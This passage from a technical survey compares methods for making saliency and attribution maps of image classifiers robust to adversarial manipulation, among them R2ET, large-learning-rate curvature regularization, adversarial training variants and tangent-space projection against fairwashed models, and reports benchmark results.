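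Wang and colleagues tested SSR with optimized attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Under the attack that lowers the highest scores, SSR raised the Spearman total for the plain gradient from 1.85 to 2.21 out of 3 and cut the cosine distance from 0.70 to 0.45. Adversarial training reached 2.01 and 0.55. SSR took 0.18 hours per epoch (one pass through the training data) and reached a training accuracy of 81.2%, while adversarial training took 0.24 hours and reached 82.9%. Under the other attack, adversarial training did better than SSR for Integrated Gradients, with a cosine distance of 0.29 against 0.33. IG-NORM, a third method that trains against attacks on Integrated Gradients, had by far the steadiest maps, but its accuracy was only 49.5% and the researchers found it sensitive to the initial weights.

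### Protecting the order of the top features

A small Hessian limits how far the scores move, but users often look only at which features rank highest. If two features score 0.31 and 0.30, a change of 0.02 can swap their order. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, therefore proposed R2ET, a method that widens the gaps between scores as well as lowering the curvature.

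Let hᵢⱼ(x) be the score of a top-k feature i minus the score of a feature j outside the top k. The ranking "thickness" Θ of the pair is the average gap along the straight line from x to a perturbed input, averaged over perturbed inputs. For perturbations of size up to ε, its lower bound is

Θ ≥ hᵢⱼ(x) − (ε/2) · ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

where Hᵢ is row i of the Hessian. A wide gap and a small Hessian both raise this bound, so R2ET minimizes

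L₀ − λ₁ · Σ hᵢⱼ(x) + λ₂ · ‖H(x)‖

with the sum running over all pairs of a top feature and another feature. With λ₁ = 0, only the Hessian penalty remains.

Thickness is an average, so two features can swap order even when it is positive. Suppose the gap between them is 0.15, ε is 0.1 and ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ is 2. The average gap is then at least 0.05, but the gap at the far end of the line could fall to 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, which reverses their order.

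Estimating the thickness directly would require gradients at many points around each training input. The bound uses only the input and takes two backward passes to evaluate. Adversarial training has to search for a harmful perturbation first, so with ten search steps it would take about ten times as much computation. A faster variant, R2ET-mm, compares only k pairs, matching features just above the cutoff with features just below it.

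Chen and colleagues attacked the networks in two ways. The distance attack maximized the squared distance between the original and manipulated maps, and the ranking attack tried to push the top features out of the top k. On ADHD, a dataset of brain networks, an undefended model had a top-50 overlap of 81% under the distance attack but 46% under the ranking attack. A defense tested only against the distance attack could therefore look much stronger than it is. The table gives the percentage overlap under the ranking attack.

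| Training method | Adult (k = 8) | Bank (k = 8) | COMPAS (k = 8) | CIFAR-10 (k = 50) | ADHD (k = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 83.0 | 84.2 | 66.5 | 45.5 |
| Weight decay | 91.7 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 64.2 | 47.6 |
| Softplus | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.5 | 67.2 | 42.5 |
| Estimated Hessian penalty | 87.1 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 77.1 | 58.2 |
| SSR | 91.2 | 76.3 | 82.1 | n/a | n/a |
| R2ET, gaps only (λ₂ = 0) | 97.5 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 67.3 | 60.7 |
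| R2ET | 92.1 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| R2ET-mm | 87.8 | 75.1 | 82.1 | 78.0 | 58.8 |

On Adult, Bank and COMPAS, which are tables of personal records with fewer than 30 features after processing, the Hessian penalty was no better than ordinary training. This supports the argument that low curvature alone does not protect a feature ranking. The penalty helped considerably on images and brain networks, where adding the gap term helped further only on ADHD and, in the faster variant, slightly on CIFAR-10. No version of R2ET was best on every dataset. Plain softplus training did best on COMPAS, and R2ET without its Hessian term beat the full method on Adult and Bank.

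The researchers left SSR out of the image tests because they considered that calculating its eigenvalues required too much computation. Wang and colleagues had trained it on CIFAR-10 with their 10 × 10 shortcut, so its omission does not mean that SSR is impractical for small images.

### Lower curvature from a larger learning rate

All these penalties require extra computation or extra settings to tune. In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues showed that a developer can get much of the benefit by raising the learning rate, a setting that every training run already has. They call this implicit curvature regularization. They trained their networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time.

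Gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot settle at a minimum where the loss curves sharply. For example, the loss (a/2)w² has a single weight w and curvature a. With learning rate η, each update multiplies w by 1 − ηa. If a is greater than 2/η, the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time and training diverges. Training can therefore converge where the curvature is below 400 with a learning rate of 0.005, but only where it is below 4 with a rate of 0.5. Earlier theoretical work found a similar limit for networks with many weights, where the total curvature of the loss with respect to the weights is at most about 2/η near convergence.

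That limit concerns the weights, whereas explanations depend on curvature with respect to the input. The two are related because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights. In a model with one linear layer, z = w · x, the gradient with respect to the input is w and the gradient with respect to the weights is x, so

(‖x‖² / ‖w‖²) · ‖∇ₓz‖² = ‖∇_w z‖²

In deeper networks the equality becomes an inequality, and a more complicated factor c(x) replaces ‖x‖²/‖w‖². Low total curvature in the weights still keeps the input curvature low, provided c(x) does not shrink as the learning rate grows.

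The theory assumes a constant learning rate, a smooth loss and training close to convergence. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the assumption about c(x) only on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In that network, the benefit appeared well before convergence. The theory describes only a tendency, so a network trained at a low learning rate can still end up in a flat region by chance.

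The main comparison used ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity is the distance between the original and attacked gradient maps, each scaled to length 1, minus a very small term for any change in the output. It ranges from 0 to about 2. A value of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35° between the maps, and 0.10 to about 6°.

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity | Training cost |
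|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | Standard |
| Smooth activations during training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | Standard |
| Smooth activations substituted after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | Standard |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times as slow |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | An extra forward and backward pass |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | Standard |

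The ResNet-50 whose ReLUs the researchers replaced with softplus after training has the best sensitivity score, but its accuracy is 10%, which is what guessing would achieve with ten classes. Its heat maps barely change because the network no longer distinguishes the images. In the fixed-network defense of the previous section, the original network would still predict well, but the heat maps would explain the softplus copy. A sensitivity score therefore means little without the accuracy of the explained network.

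The large learning rate matched the explicit penalty's robustness and came within one percentage point of its accuracy, with no extra computation per training step. On ResNet-50 it also lowered the sensitivity of Grad-CAM from 0.22 to 0.05 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.10 to 0.05.

The comparison favors the large learning rate in some respects. The baseline's rate was 0.005, a hundredth of the 0.5 used for the improved ResNet-50, because several of the other methods failed to train at high rates. A developer who already uses a fairly high rate would presumably gain less. Adversarial training used perturbations of at most 0.0001, far below the attack's radius of 1, so its score of 0.21 probably understates what it can do. The explicit penalty applies to the size of the input gradient, not the Hessian, so its result is not a direct test of the method of Dombrowski and colleagues.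 The attacks on gradient-based maps ran for only ten steps, compared with 50 in Wang and colleagues' tests.

The gain is less clear for transformers. The researchers gave most of their vision transformers ReLU activations to measure the effect of smoother ones. The version with the usual GELU scored 0.07 at the low learning rate, the same as the ReLU version at the high rate. The high rate also improved accuracy, but using a single large rate for the whole network made training unstable, so the final classification layer had to learn at a tenth of the rate used for the rest.

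The ranking of the methods also changed on smaller images. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the baseline's sensitivity was 0.35. The large learning rate lowered it to 0.24, adversarial training to 0.18 and softplus training to 0.08, while the explicit penalty raised it to 0.57. For Integrated Gradients, the large learning rate raised sensitivity slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14. All the networks were trained from scratch on small datasets, so the effect is untested on the full ImageNet and on fine-tuned pretrained models. The theory also doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which developers commonly use for transformers.

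### Why attention maps do not benefit

Transformers allow another kind of attribution, based on attention weights. They divide an image into patches, and each layer computes weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. Some explanation methods display these weights directly, while attention rollout combines them across layers to trace the influence of each patch. These maps do not depend on the gradient, so lowering the input curvature does not necessarily make them more stable.

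How much an attacker can change an attention map depends on how concentrated the attention can become. The softmax function makes the attention weights positive, with a sum of 1. With two patches, an attacker who can move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes the map by 1.41. If the layer can only produce weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest possible change is 0.28. Mehrpanah and colleagues express this with entropy, which is highest when the attention is spread evenly. They proved that the limit on the change shrinks as the layer's lowest attainable entropy rises. Large learning rates steady gradient maps, but they can make attention maps more fragile because they tend to produce larger attention parameters, which allow more concentrated attention and hence lower entropy.

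That happened on Imagenette, where the large learning rate raised the sensitivity of attention rollout from 0.12 to 0.35. The baseline was more stable, but its attention was almost uniform (its average entropy was 5.26 out of a possible 5.27) and so revealed little about which patches mattered.

To test whether the normalization was responsible, the researchers replaced softmax with kernelized attention, which applies GELU to the two sets of numbers that a layer compares, multiplies them and does not force the results to add up to 1. The large learning rate then reduced the sensitivity of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17 and that of the last layer's raw attention from 0.47 to 0.33. But the sensitivity of an explainer that combines attention with gradients rose from 0.73 to 1.01. Rollout's 0.17 was still worse than the softmax baseline's 0.12, although the rollout maps from kernelized attention were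 more concentrated and therefore more informative.

The researchers present kernelized attention as a test of their explanation, not a finished defense. The improvement appeared with GELU but not with the other activations they tried, including softplus. On STL-10, which has few labeled images, the large rate raised the sensitivity of rollout under kernelized attention from 0.12 to 0.61. Developers also cannot reuse pretrained softmax transformer weights after the change, so they would have to train a model from scratch.

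## Adversarial training for stable explanations

Adversarial training searches for the small input changes that do the most damage, as an attacker would, and trains the network to withstand them. Researchers first used it to protect predictions, and since 2019 they have adapted it to protect explanations. A large comparison in 2026 found that the original version often protects explanations better than the adaptations do.

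### A search inside the training loop

Ordinary adversarial training looks for network weights θ that minimize the average, over the training data, of

max ℓ(x′, y; θ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ℓ is the training loss and y is the correct label. The inner search finds a change to each training image that raises the loss as much as possible within the limit ε. The outer update then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The usual inner search, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps and trims the total change back to the limit after each one. It can miss the worst case, so adversarial training provides no certificate.

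To protect explanations, the inner search looks for the change that most disturbs the attribution φ:

ℓ(x, y; θ) + λ · max D(φ(x), φ(x′))

where D is a distance between attributions and λ sets the weight given to stability. This takes more computation. A gradient-based attribution is already a derivative, so both the search and the update need second derivatives.

### Robust Attribution Regularization

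Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization* (RAR), measured the disturbance with Integrated Gradients. Their path runs from the original image x to the perturbed image x′, not from a black baseline, and the scores explain the change in the loss instead of the class score. The objective is

ℓ(x) + λ · max s(IG(x, x′))

where s reduces the list of scores to one number. Suppose s adds up the scores and λ = 1. By completeness, the sum equals ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), so the objective becomes

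ℓ(x) + max [ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x)] = max ℓ(x′)

which is ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training therefore already restrains attributions to some extent, but positive and negative scores can cancel. If a perturbation raises the loss by 0.5 through one pixel and lowers it by 0.5 through another, the sum is 0, although the absolute scores add up to 1. The researchers proposed two objectives that use absolute scores:

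IG-NORM: ℓ(x) + λ · max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁

IG-SUM-NORM: max [ℓ(x′) + β · ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁]

For a one-layer model with a standard type of loss, using absolute scores provably makes no difference. The worst perturbation pushes every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so all the scores are positive and none cancel out. Deeper networks lack this property.

The penalty is related to, but not the same as, the change in the map that a user sees. For example, when the input to f = x₁x₂ moves from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), the displayed scores, computed with a baseline of (0, 0), rise from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.55, 0.55), a change of (0.05, 0.05). Integrated Gradients along the path between the two inputs gives (0.1, 0). Both sum to 0.1, but they divide it differently between the two features.

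In tests on flower photographs, IG-SUM-NORM raised the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scored pixels before and after an attack from 8% to 66%, compared with 56% for ordinary adversarial training. But training did not work as well as intended. With IG-NORM on MNIST, the ordinary loss ended at about 1, while the attribution penalty was still between 10 and 20. Chen, Wu and colleagues suspected that the second derivatives made training unstable, particularly in deeper networks. This may be related to the low accuracy that Wang and colleagues later found for IG-NORM on CIFAR-10.

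### A general framework

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, generalized the approach to any differentiable explainer and any smooth distance D. Their framework has two objectives:

ℓ(x) + λ · max D(φ(x′), φ_target)

max [ℓ(x′) + λ · D(φ(x′), φ_target)]

The target map is normally the explanation of the unperturbed image, but it can be a human annotation if one exists. When λ = 0, the second objective is ordinary adversarial training.

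The researchers tested one version of each, AAT and AdvAAT. Both use Integrated Gradients and the distance (1 − r)/2, where r is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. The researchers would have preferred top-k overlap or Kendall correlation, but neither is differentiable. AAT protects only the explanation, while AdvAAT also protects the prediction. The table compares them with ordinary adversarial training and with Align, an earlier method that trains a model's gradients to resemble the input image. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and "attacked accuracy" is accuracy under a separate attack on the predictions.

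| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attacked accuracy | CIFAR-10 top-100 overlap | Restricted ImageNet accuracy | Restricted ImageNet attacked accuracy | Restricted ImageNet top-300 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.0% | 0.17 | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 80.3% | 43.9% | 0.66 | 80.0% | 68.2% | 0.81 |
| Align | 89.8% | 37.6% | 0.93 | 82.3% | 67.7% | 0.92 |
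| AAT | 73.7% | 0.4% | 0.86 | 88.4% | 0.02% | 0.91 |
| AdvAAT | 72.2% | 24.9% | 0.90 | 80.2% | 61.1% | 0.90 |

Align's CIFAR-10 results, which come from its inventors, were at least as good as those of the new methods. On MNIST, however, its overlap was only 0.52, compared with 0.76 for AAT. Ivankay and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the black background of the digits. A pixel with a value of zero adds nothing to the alignment, whatever its gradient.

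AAT made explanations much more stable but gave predictions almost no protection. Protecting predictions also protected explanations considerably. The 2026 comparison found the same asymmetry.

The results also depended on the networks' random starting weights. When the researchers trained networks on MNIST from seven kinds of random starting weights, accuracy barely varied, but the overlap for gradient maps ranged from 0.11 to 0.40 with ordinary adversarial training and from 0.30 to 0.39 with AAT. A comparison based on one training run per method could therefore rank the methods wrongly.

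### Protecting the pixels that matter most

RAR penalizes a change of 0.1 equally whether a pixel's score was 0.5 or 0.01. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, kept a similar inner search but changed the outer update, which minimizes

ℓ(x′) + λ · (L_CACR + L_WACR)

The weighted attribution change term, L_WACR, penalizes the change ΔA in a pixel's original score A. The penalty is |ΔA| if the change weakens the score or reverses its sign, and |A · ΔA| if it strengthens the score. For a pixel with a score of 0.5, a drop of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.1, and a rise of 0.1 adds 0.05. For a pixel with a score of 0.1, the same rise adds only 0.01.

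The contrastive term, L_CACR, concerns the shape of the maps. It converts the map for the correct class and the map for the most likely wrong class into probability distributions over the pixels. It then compares each with a uniform distribution U:

L_CACR = KL(U ‖ P_wrong) − KL(U ‖ P_correct)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Minimizing this term concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels and spreads out the wrong class's map. This approach assumes that an object usually fills only a small part of a picture, which suits an image of a flower in a garden better than one of a disease that affects both lungs.

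The table gives the top-k overlap of Integrated Gradients maps under attack, with accuracy on ordinary images in parentheses. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale images of clothing, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

| Images | Ordinary training | Ordinary adversarial training | RAR (IG-SUM-NORM) | Sarkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6% (99.2%) | 62.6% (98.4%) | 72.5% (98.3%) | 81.0% (98.4%) |
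| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0% (90.9%) | 46.1% (85.7%) | 72.1% (85.4%) | 81.5% (85.5%) |
| GTSRB | 54.2% (98.6%) | 68.9% (97.6%) | 74.0% (95.7%) | 77.2% (97.6%) |
| Flowers | 8.1% (86.8%) | 55.9% (83.8%) | 66.3% (82.4%) | 69.5% (83.1%) |

The new terms improved on RAR for every dataset without lowering accuracy further, and added at most 20% to 25% to RAR's training time. Each term alone gave most of the benefit. On Fashion-MNIST, the overlap was 78.8% with only the contrastive term and at most 80.2% in every other reduced version tested.

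### Training without worst-case inputs

Two later methods avoid the inner search. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, proposed ATEX, which constrains the explanation indirectly, through the network's predictions. It starts with a trained network f and trains a new network g to imitate it:

1. For a training image x, compute the explanation direction φ with SmoothGrad.
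2. Move the image a short random distance along φ to a point x₁.
3. From x₁, move a short random distance perpendicular to φ to a point x₂.
4. Train g to give the same output at x₂ as f gives at x₁.

The loss is

L(g(x), f(x)) + α · Σ L(g(x₂), f(x₁))

With two features and φ = (1, 0), the training discourages g's output from changing with the second feature, without needing second derivatives. If the output does not depend on that feature, the gradient of g has no component in that direction, so the explanation still points along φ.

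On Fashion-MNIST, with the largest perturbations tested, ATEX kept 70% of the top features under an untargeted attack, compared with 48% for a network trained with softplus alone. Accuracy was 87.0%. Tang and colleagues call ATEX efficient because a batch took 1.2 seconds, compared with 6.1 seconds for a version that directly penalized changes in the explanation. They did not compare its training time with that of ordinary adversarial training.

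Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, proposed a method that later work calls the Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC). It compares the explanation of each image with that of a randomly perturbed copy and minimizes

ℓ + λ₁ · (Euclidean distance) + λ₂ · (cosine distance)

The Euclidean term also penalizes changes in scale, which cosine distance ignores. Joo and colleagues report much more robust explanations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, without a significant loss of accuracy. But as discussed in the previous section, a random perturbation is a much milder test than one optimized by an attacker.

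### The constant-explanation problem

A network can trivially reduce a penalty that only compares φ(x) with φ(x′) to zero by giving every image the same explanation. Identical gradient maps are accurate for a linear model, because it gives each feature the same weight for every input, but a Grad-CAM map for an image classifier would be useless if it stayed the same wherever the object appeared.

Hahnemann and colleagues point out this weakness in RAR when it is adapted to other explainers. Their own methods prevent it by using the explanation from the original network, before any defensive training, as a reference. They built these methods on three established forms of adversarial training:

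- PGD-AT trains only on the perturbed image, with the loss ℓ(x′).
- TRADES trains on the clean image and adds a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images.
- MART trains on the perturbed image and adds a similar penalty, with more weight on images whose correct class the network considers unlikely.

The explanation-aware versions are X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART. For instance, X-PGD-AT minimizes

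ℓ(x′) + λ · D(φ(x′), φ_original(x))

and X-TRADES adds two terms to the TRADES loss:

λ₁ · D(φ(x), φ_original(x)) + λ₂ · D(φ(x), φ(x′))

The λ₁ term keeps the explanations of clean images close to those of the original network, and the λ₂ term makes them stable. Without the λ₁ term, a constant map would still minimize the explanation penalty. Hahnemann and colleagues consider X-PGD-AT equivalent to FAR, although AAT and AdvAAT take their target maps from the network being trained, not from the original network.

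The researchers also measured how far each defense moved the explanations of clean images. Sarkar and colleagues had made a similar check in 2020. On the flower photographs, the Spearman correlation with an ordinary network's explanations was 0.72 for ordinary adversarial training, 0.80 for RAR and 0.90 for their own method. A low correlation is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is bad, because the retrained network may actually rely on different pixels. Explanations that stay close to the originals also keep any faults the originals had.

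### The 2026 comparison

Hahnemann and colleagues tested nine defenses against six attacks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet20 (a small convolutional network) and Grad-CAM explanations. The defenses were PGD-AT, TRADES, MART, the explanation-aware versions of those three, RAR, ATEX and CRC. They trained three networks for each method and setting, and limited every perturbation to 8/255 per pixel value. The attacks were an ordinary attack on the prediction, an explanation-preserving attack, and two versions each of the prediction-preserving and dual attacks. One version aimed to make the explanation map show a square, and the other to make it as different as possible from the original.

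The fooling rate is the share of manipulated maps that came close enough to the square. Seven people helped set the threshold by judging whether sample maps resembled the square. The table covers the two attacks that aimed for the square. Training times are for one pass through the data.

| Training method | Accuracy (prediction preserved) | Fooling rate (prediction preserved) | Accuracy (dual attack) | Fooling rate (dual attack) | Accuracy on images under dual attack | Training time (seconds) |
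|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.9% | 99.8% | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% | n/a |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 76.1% | 0.1% | 35.1% | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 79.8% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 74.6% | 0.1% | 38.0% | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 77.8% | 0.5% | 26.0% | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 81.4% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 80.4% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 606 |
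| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 28.5% | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 87.8% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 31.1% | 1.3% | 120 |

The explanation-aware methods and RAR have two accuracy figures because the researchers trained separate networks for each attack.

Ordinary adversarial training reduced the fooling rate from nearly 100% to almost zero, although it never took the explanation into account. It also made the maps change much less under untargeted attacks, which tried to alter the explanation as much as possible, rather than make it show the square, while preserving the prediction. Under these attacks, the Pearson correlation between the original and manipulated maps was between 0.86 and 0.89 for the three ordinary methods, compared with 0.48 for ATEX, 0.22 for CRC, −0.40 for RAR and −0.47 without a defense.

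This training lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 to 17 percentage points. Under a dual attack, these networks misclassified more than 60% of the images, so their explanations were much better protected than their predictions.

Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training works better than the specialized methods. X-TRADES is a partial exception. Against the attack that preserved the prediction, it matched the ordinary methods' fooling rate with an accuracy of 88%, about eight points above TRADES. But its accuracy under an attack on predictions alone was 10%, compared with 41% for TRADES. X-TRADES may therefore suit a user who worries only about false explanations and can accept training that takes six times as long.

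The extra time comes mainly from the inner search for perturbed images. Ordinary adversarial training used 7 steps to find each image, while the explanation-aware methods used 200, and each of those 200 steps also had to compute and differentiate the explanation. ATEX was the slowest method, partly because its sampling could not run on two processors at once. The experiments took about 16,320 GPU hours in total.

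Defenders cannot know which false map an attacker will choose, so the researchers also tested whether protection transfers to other targets. They trained networks against dual attacks that aimed to highlight the left half of the image, then attacked them with the right half as the target, and vice versa. For X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES, X-MART and RAR, the fooling rate never exceeded 1%, so the protection evidently isn't limited to the target used in training.

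### Why the specialized methods did worse

RAR, ATEX and CRC all looked effective in their inventors' tests. The 2026 study's results probably differ partly because it used a different explainer, Grad-CAM. Chen, Wu and colleagues designed RAR for Integrated Gradients, and the 2026 study had to replace its path integral with a direct comparison of Grad-CAM maps. Tang and colleagues designed ATEX around the gradient map. Joo and colleagues tested CRC with several explainers, but not with Grad-CAM. The 2026 study also reused published settings for ATEX and CRC instead of tuning them for Grad-CAM.

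Hahnemann and colleagues also used stronger attacks. They tuned them to each defended network and ran them for 500 steps, whereas Ivankay and colleagues had used 7 steps to test explanations.

The explanation-aware methods may also have had too little training. To limit computation, the researchers chose their settings after only three to six passes through the data, compared with ten for ordinary adversarial training. More training might have improved these methods, but it would have widened the gap in computation between them and ordinary adversarial training.

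These reasons do not explain why RAR and X-PGD-AT failed against prediction-preserving attacks only when trained on such attacks. When they were trained on ordinary attacks on the prediction instead, the fooling rate on the same test fell from 98.3% to 0.2% for RAR and from 99.9% to 0.2% for X-PGD-AT. Each method's loss function stayed the same, so the drop came from the change in training images.

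One possible explanation is that a prediction-preserving attack pushes the image toward its correct class. The classification loss on that image would then be close to zero, so the network would not learn to resist attacks on its predictions. The stability of its explanations would depend entirely on the explanation penalty, which is hard to optimize. If so, the failed RAR variant is not a fair test of IG-SUM-NORM, whose inner search raises the classification loss along with the attribution penalty. But X-TRADES succeeded with prediction-preserving training images, so this explanation is incomplete.

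It is also unclear why protecting predictions protects explanations so well. Tang and colleagues proved a simple link for the gradient map. If the network gives the correct class a probability f, the usual loss is −log f, and its gradient is −∇f/f. The direction that raises the loss fastest is therefore opposite to the gradient map. Resisting attacks on the prediction requires keeping this gradient small. But even a small gradient can change direction, and a heat map scaled to a fixed range would show the change clearly.

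Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the alignment between a network's gradient map and the input image. On MNIST and ImageNet, networks with more robust predictions generally had closer alignment. This may help explain why adversarial training could stabilize explanations, since a map that follows the contours of an image should change little if the image changes little. Their theory also allows robustness and alignment to diverge in nonlinear networks, and they left open when and why this happens. Hahnemann and colleagues also say the reasons for their own result are unclear. They expect it to hold for larger datasets and networks but have not tested this.

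### Smoothing inside an adversarially trained network

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) reported a possible drawback of adversarial training. It made explanations more stable under random image noise but worsened relative output stability, which compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's output. On Fashion-MNIST, this measure rose from 11.0 to 13.1 for the gradient map, where lower is better.

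The measure can increase even when the explanations change less, because it divides by the change in the output, which adversarial training also reduces. If training halved the change in the explanation and cut the change in the output to a quarter, the measure would double.

To improve it, the researchers added a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block of the network:

A + Conv(G(A))

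A is the set of internal feature maps, G blurs each map slightly with a Gaussian filter, and Conv is a learned layer that recombines the blurred maps. Adding A back lets the network keep fine detail. The block stays in the network during both training and use, so the explanation describes the same model that makes the prediction.

| Measure (gradient map where relevant) | Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
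|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy | Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Relative output stability | Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability | Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Smoothing recovered more than half of the lost output stability on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette but almost none on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette it reduced accuracy by another four points. The researchers also tested faithfulness by removing the highest-scored pixels and measuring how much the network's accuracy fell. Smoothing improved faithfulness on this test for gradient maps on all three datasets, but slightly worsened it for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette.

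The researchers also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the average trust rating was 2.0 for ordinary training and 3.1 for adversarial training, with or without smoothing. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% of the participants found the smoothed network's maps easiest to understand. These ratings measure how convincing a map looks, and a false explanation can also look convincing. The stability tests used random noise, so they do not show how well the smoothing block resists an attacker who targets the explanation.

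## Correcting explanations when the model itself has been altered

The defenses described so far assume that the developer is honest and that any manipulation lies in the input, so they offer little protection when the company that supplies a model has altered it to hide what it relies on. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three ImageNet classifiers so that their heat maps highlighted uninformative regions, such as the edges of the picture. Accuracy usually fell by only about two percentage points, and the false maps also appeared on images not used in the retraining.

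The altered networks' heat maps were false because the networks still relied on much the same pixels as before. In one test, Heo and colleagues disturbed pixels in the order given by the original heat map, and the original and altered networks lost confidence at nearly the same rate. Disturbing pixels in the order given by the false map lowered confidence less than disturbing them at random.

### Why smoothing and robust training fall short

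Smoothing averages the gradients at nearby inputs, so it doesn't remove a false component if the supplier has added the same one to all of them. Robust training doesn't help either, because the supplier controls the training. Heo and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 and then altered its explanations while the adversarial training continued. The network kept its accuracy on ordinary and attacked images, but its Grad-CAM maps became false. Adding random noise to the weights of an altered network did not restore the true maps.

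Smoothing can still force an attacker to sacrifice more of the model's accuracy. To produce convincingly false SmoothGrad maps, the researchers had to give up about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses). A buyer would probably notice this loss. However, the researchers had designed that alteration for the plain gradient map, so one designed for SmoothGrad might reduce accuracy less.

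### What the training data leave undetermined

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explained why a supplier can change explanations so freely. Realistic data lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are features. For example, a version of MNIST that Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built for *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* has 1,024 pixels per image, but the images vary in only 10 independent ways. Each image therefore has 10 tangent directions, along which a small change yields another realistic digit. Training and testing reveal how the model's output changes along these directions but almost nothing about how it changes along the other 1,014.

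A model with two features shows the consequence. Suppose all real data lie on the line x₂ = 0, and compare

f(x) = 2x₁ and g(x) = 2x₁ + 50x₂

The two models give identical outputs on every real input, so accuracy tests on real data can't distinguish them. But the gradient map is (2, 0) for f and (2, 50) for g, so g's map makes the second feature look 25 times as important as the first. The gradient of g is the same everywhere, so its map is perfectly stable, SmoothGrad also returns (2, 50), and a low-curvature penalty has no curvature to reduce.

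Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For any classifier and any target explanation, another classifier exists that gives the same output everywhere on the data manifold and has a gradient map close to the target. If the manifold has d dimensions, the input has D features and all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error between the map and the target is at most d/D. For the MNIST version above, this bound is less than 0.01. The theorem also covers Gradient × Input and one form of LRP. It proves only that such a classifier exists, so in practice a supplier has to approximate it by retraining.

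### Projecting the explanation onto realistic directions

The defense that Anders and colleagues propose, tangent-space projection, keeps only the part of the explanation that the data determine. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the tangent directions q₁, …, q_d at the input, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others.
2. Form the projection matrix P = Σ qᵢqᵢᵀ.
3. Replace the explanation φ with Pφ, which discards everything perpendicular to the tangent directions.

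In the two-feature example, the only tangent direction is (1, 0). The projection turns (2, 50) into (2, 0), so the false score on x₂ disappears and both models receive the same explanation. The user does not need the original model, which a dishonest supplier would probably not provide.

Anders and colleagues also give a lending example in which every applicant's taxes are exactly 40% of income. The original model has weights of 0.9 for gender, 0.1 for income and 0 for taxes. The altered model makes identical decisions about real applicants, but its explanation highlights income and taxes. After projection, the gradient map is about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03) for both models, which exposes the reliance on gender. Taxes also receive a small score, even though the original model gives them no weight, because income and taxes always change together and the data cannot separate their effects.

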